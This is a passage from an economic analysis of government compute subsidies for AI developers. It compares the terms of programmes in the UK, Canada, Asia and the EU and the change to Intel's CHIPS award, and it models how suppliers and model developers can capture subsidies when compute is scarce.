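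Sovereign AI also has up to £180 million to buy AI products that meet government needs, such as tools for the health service (Sovereign AI's *Procurement*). A company can receive this production-linked support alongside free compute. Some companies also receive cash. In November 2026 the fund invested in Potential Sciences, a chemistry start-up raising at least £10 million, and gave it compute (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup using AI*). If such a company does well, it will be hard to tell how much the free compute helped.

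### Canada's refunds

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund instead refunds part of what companies spend on compute. The original rules, in the *Program Guide* (2025) from the country's innovation ministry (ISED), covered two-thirds of the cost of compute in Canada and half of the cost elsewhere. In November 2026 the government raised the rate to 80 percent for compute from Canadian-owned providers and kept it at 50 percent for other providers, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access*. The fund now has C$1 billion and has committed over C$118 million of it to 89 companies, an average of about C$1.3 million each.

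The refund works like a discount for some companies and like a fixed grant for others, because it applies to at most C$5 million of costs per project. A start-up that plans to spend C$2 million pays 20 cents for each additional dollar of compute it includes in its application. A company that would have spent C$8 million anyway receives C$4 million but still pays full price for any additional compute, so its refund is almost an unconditional grant.

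The government pays only after the company has paid its supplier, which is a problem for a company short of cash. Suppose a start-up has C$1 million for compute and can't borrow. It spends the money, gets C$800,000 back, spends that and gets C$640,000 back. If it keeps doing this, it can eventually buy C$5 million of compute, but if each refund takes three months, it buys less than C$3 million in the first year. With a C$4 million grant in advance, it could buy the full C$5 million at once.

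Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees, a compute contract that is signed or in progress, and either revenue or investment from at least a Series A round (usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital). These rules protect the government from funding companies that can't complete their projects, but they favour companies that were already going to buy compute. ISED's guide lists market potential, financial capacity and benefits to Canada among the selection factors, but not whether the project would go ahead without support.

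Some of the awards are loans. ISED can require a company to repay all the money, or waive repayment if the company reaches milestones such as bringing a product to market. Two companies with the same refund rate can therefore have very different incentives.

### Programmes in Asia and the European Union

Four other programmes show how much the terms vary.

| Programme | What developers receive | What determines the amount |
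|---|---|---|
| South Korea's foundation model contest | Chips, data and other help, from about 530 billion won pledged in 2025 | Surviving an evaluation roughly every six months |
| Japan's GENIAC | Subsidised compute for selected projects, with about 8.4 billion yen for the first round in 2024 | The approved costs of the project |
| IndiaAI Mission | Up to 40 percent off the price of compute, in a five-year programme worth about 104 billion rupees | Hours rented |
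| EU AI Factories | Free supercomputer time for start-ups and small companies | The size of the application, from 5,000 GPU hours to over 50,000 |

South Korea ties its support most closely to capability. It chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate some at each stage until two remained, so each team's chips for the next stage depend on how good its current model is. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI, then opened a place for a new entrant. Naver failed a requirement that teams build their own models, because it had used a component of a Chinese one. Such a requirement can reduce what a lab achieves per chip, because the lab has to use compute to recreate something it could have copied.

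Japan's programme has some of the same effect without formal eliminations, because a company that hopes to win again has a reason to show results. It chose 10 projects for its first round, 20 for its second and 24 for its third. India links its discount to production, but it has also made some very large awards. Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages, won access to 4,096 chips for six months, or about 18 million GPU hours. That is 18 times the largest British award.

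The European programme is closest to the British one, since a company receives a fixed number of hours for an approved project. Large companies cannot get the free hours set aside for start-ups, so a start-up that grows too much could lose them. This gives start-ups a slight reason to stay small, though few founders would turn down a large investment for free computing time.

None of the six governments appears to have published an estimate of how much compute its recipients would have used without support. Canada received about 1,500 requests, far more than it has funded, and Britain also turned many companies away. If officials kept the scores they gave applicants, researchers could compare companies just above and below the cut-off, as Howell did with energy start-ups.

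### Intel: fewer milestones, but at a price

In 2025 the American government removed some of the conditions on its support for Intel, a rare example of milestone payments becoming more flexible funding. Changing an existing award in this way could show whether conditions matter, although Intel makes chips and doesn't compete to build the leading AI models.

Under a 2024 agreement, Intel was to receive up to $7.86 billion as it met targets for building and running American factories. It had received $2.2 billion by August 2025, when the government agreed to put $8.9 billion into new Intel shares. Of this, $5.7 billion was the remaining factory money and $3.2 billion was for making secure chips for the military. According to Intel's filing with the securities regulator, the amended agreement removed the earlier project milestones. Intel received the $5.7 billion within days. The government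 also gave up its rights to reclaim earlier grants and to share in profits from the factories.

The new terms no longer tied the factory money to a construction schedule, but some conditions remained. Intel couldn't use the money for dividends or share buybacks, and the military money still depended on work for the military programme. The government also gained a right to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, which limited Intel's freedom to sell that business.

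Intel also had to give the government shares in return, so the deal was a sale of shares at a discount rather than an unconditional grant. The government paid $20.47 a share on a day when the shares closed at $24.80, which made its 433 million shares worth about $10.7 billion. If Intel had met its milestones, its shareholders would have had the money without giving up any of the company.

Removing the milestones should have reduced Intel's investment if they had been driving it, and the early payment should have increased investment if a shortage of cash had been holding it back. Neither effect is visible in Intel's plans in the following months. In July, before the deal, Intel had cancelled planned factories in Germany and Poland, slowed construction in Ohio and forecast about $18 billion of gross capital spending for the year. The forecast was unchanged in October, and in January 2026 the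 company expected to spend the same or slightly less in the coming year. It also repaid $4.3 billion of debt in the quarter when the government's money arrived.

This is only weak evidence that the new terms had no effect. Factories take years to plan, and Intel said it had already spent at least $7.87 billion on eligible projects, so the milestones may have had little influence left. Within a few weeks of the deal, Nvidia also agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest $2 billion, which makes the effect of the government's money hard to isolate.

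Government shareholdings don't always come with fewer conditions. In May 2026 the Trump administration announced $2 billion in grants and investments for nine quantum computing companies. Semafor's *Big names missing from Trump's quantum investment* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the companies would have to meet technical milestones to get the money, as the mining company USA Rare Earth had to.

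### Who gains when compute is scarce

When suppliers can't provide more compute, they can capture much of the money that governments give companies to buy it, as landowners capture part of farm payments.

Suppose a market has 100 units of compute at $1 million each. Start-ups spend $20 million and other buyers spend $80 million, whatever the price. A government then gives the start-ups $10 million, which they spend on compute, so total spending rises to $110 million. If there are still only 100 units, the price must rise to $1.1 million per unit. The table compares this with cases in which supply can grow.

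| | Price per unit | Start-ups' compute | Other buyers' compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | $1 million | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Grant, fixed supply | $1.1 million | 27.3 | 72.7 | 100 |
| Grant, supply rises 1% for each 1% rise in price | $1.05 million | 28.6 | 76.3 | 104.9 |
| Grant, unlimited supply at the same price | $1 million | 30 | 80 | 110 |

With fixed supply, the suppliers' revenue rises by the full $10 million although they provide no more compute. The start-ups gain 7.3 units, but only because other buyers lose the same amount. In the third case, the suppliers have to pay for the additional 4.9 units, and their profit rises by about $5 million. In the last case, the recipients get the full benefit and nobody loses. If the government instead spent the $10 million on discounts for start-ups, the effects in this example would be the same, because the total spent on their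 compute would also be $30 million.

Grants raise the price of compute only if recipients use them to buy more of it. A developer that can already finance all the compute it wants would keep the money, as in the benchmark, so neither the price nor anyone's compute would change. Suppliers gain most from support for companies that are short of money, because those companies are the most likely to buy more compute in response.

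Funding can raise researchers' pay when they are scarce, just as it can raise the price of scarce chips. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that American government spending on research raised the salaries of scientists and engineers. He estimated that studies which ignored this could overstate the spending's effect on the amount of research by 30 to 50 percent. If many AI labs receive cash at the same time and compete for the same few hundred experts, some of the money will likewise go into higher pay.

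Canada's latest rules could increase the suppliers' share. A company pays 20 percent of the bill if it rents from a Canadian-owned provider and 50 percent if it rents from a foreign one. The Canadian provider could therefore charge up to two and a half times as much before the customer would save money by switching. Under the original rules, a company paid 33 percent for compute in Canada and 50 percent for compute elsewhere, so compute in Canada could cost only one and a half times as much. Competition between Canadian-owned providers would keep prices below this limit, but that competition is weak if they are all full. High prices would also use up a company's C$5 million allowance sooner, so applicants still have a reason to bargain.

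Supply seems tight. Ali Asaria of the AI company Transformer Lab said that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price" (quoted in Scott, 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*). Companies that build data centres can therefore choose their customers. They prefer established foreign firms with good credit to young Canadian ones, so a refund is little help to a start-up that can't get a contract.

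In November 2026, the Canadian government announced a plan to use guarantees and purchase agreements to give Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of compute. Canada now has about 300 megawatts of AI data centres. The details are not final, but the government may bring start-ups together and promise data-centre builders that somebody will pay for the compute the start-ups have ordered. Builders could then borrow against that promise. This should increase the total supply of compute more than refunds would, because it helps suppliers expand, but taxpayers could end up paying for compute that nobody uses. A separate supercomputer programme also aims to increase the total compute available to Canadian researchers, according to ISED's *Program guide*.

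Even a new data centre may not increase the world's compute right away. If chipmakers are producing all they can, the chips for a Canadian data centre would otherwise have gone to another country. Over several years, a guaranteed buyer gives chipmakers and power companies a reason to expand, and the market moves toward the lower rows of the table.

Giving a developer free time on an existing public machine doesn't raise the market price of compute, but it does take that time from another user. Britain's start-ups are getting access to machines the government previously reserved for research, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. Until the government adds more chips, the hours start-ups gain will probably come from university teams. Britain plans to expand its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030, which would ease this conflict if demand doesn't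 grow just as fast.

### How a model developer can absorb its customers' subsidy

Many small AI companies build applications on another company's model instead of training their own. If a government subsidises their use of the model, the model's developer may raise its fee.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* uses a two-period economic model. In the first period, an application company can use only one developer's AI model. In the second, a rival developer offers another. Experience with the first AI model makes it cheaper for the company to keep using it, so the developer may charge a low fee at first to win a loyal customer. The developer also chooses how open to be, such as how many tools and technical details to publish. Greater openness makes its AI model easier to adapt, but also makes it easier for the customer to switch to the rival later.

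In one of the paper's numerical examples, the developer can charge a fee of either 0.8 or 2.5 per unit of use, and the government pays 0.5 of it. The result depends on how much the customer's experience lowers its later costs. The table, calculated with the paper's formulas, shows the outcome when the paper's measure of this effect is 0.185.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.5 per unit |
|---|---|---|
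| Developer's first-period fee | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| What the customer pays after the subsidy | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Use in the first period | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Use in the second period | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Developer's total revenue from fees | 9.6 | 11.7 |

The government spends about 5.1, yet total use falls by 15 percent. The subsidy increases use at either fee, but the developer earns more from each added unit at the high fee, so it gives up the low introductory fee. It also becomes less open, which raises the customer's costs of adapting the AI model.

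This perverse result is possible but may be rare. With these numbers, it occurs only when the measure of experience is between about 0.180 and 0.187, out of a range from zero to about 0.26. Between about 0.050 and 0.066, the same subsidy leads the developer to become fully open, and the customer, both developers and users all gain, before counting the cost to taxpayers. Elsewhere, the developer doesn't change its first-period fee, partly because it can choose between only two fees. A real developer could respond to a subsidy with a small increase, but real customers often have several models to choose from at the start, which makes any increase harder to impose.

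Other markets offer better evidence of capture. The paper cites a 2018 study by Robert Collinson and Peter Ganong, who found that when the American government made housing vouchers more generous across the board, rents rose and the quality of homes hardly improved.

An unconditional grant to the application company would give the developer less reason to raise its fee. As in the benchmark, the grant doesn't change how much model use a well-financed company buys, so the developer's best fee stays the same. A company short of cash may spend the grant on more model use, and the developer could then gain from charging more. A compute grant could let the company run an open model itself, which would limit what any developer could charge it.

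### Small developers and the frontier

Most of these programmes are too small to matter to a leading developer. Canada's C$1 billion fund would cover about five days of OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending. In the United States, leading developers are instead giving compute to public research. Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing in October 2026 to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, according to MeriTalk. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each.

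The pledges probably cost the companies less than $2.4 billion, because a company can value its own products at the price it charges customers. The pledges may also bring the companies business later. Amazon Web Services, for example, will give researchers up to $50 million in credits over three years, which they can use under their existing contracts with the company.

Some public money in the same programme goes to companies. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profit groups in the first 278 team awards. The government required large teams to include an industry partner. These awards fund scientific projects, so a developer has to do the project work to receive the money.

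Moving compute from a leading developer to a small one slows the leader proportionally much less than it speeds up the small one. Suppose chips are scarce, and a programme moves 100 units of compute from a lab that has 10,000 to one that has 100. Under the square-root rule that Gan assumes, the large lab's progress slows by half a percent, while the small lab's speeds up by 41 percent. The world's best models would arrive only slightly later, but one more company might be able to build a good one. If suppliers could instead provide 100 new units, the large lab wouldn't slow down at all.
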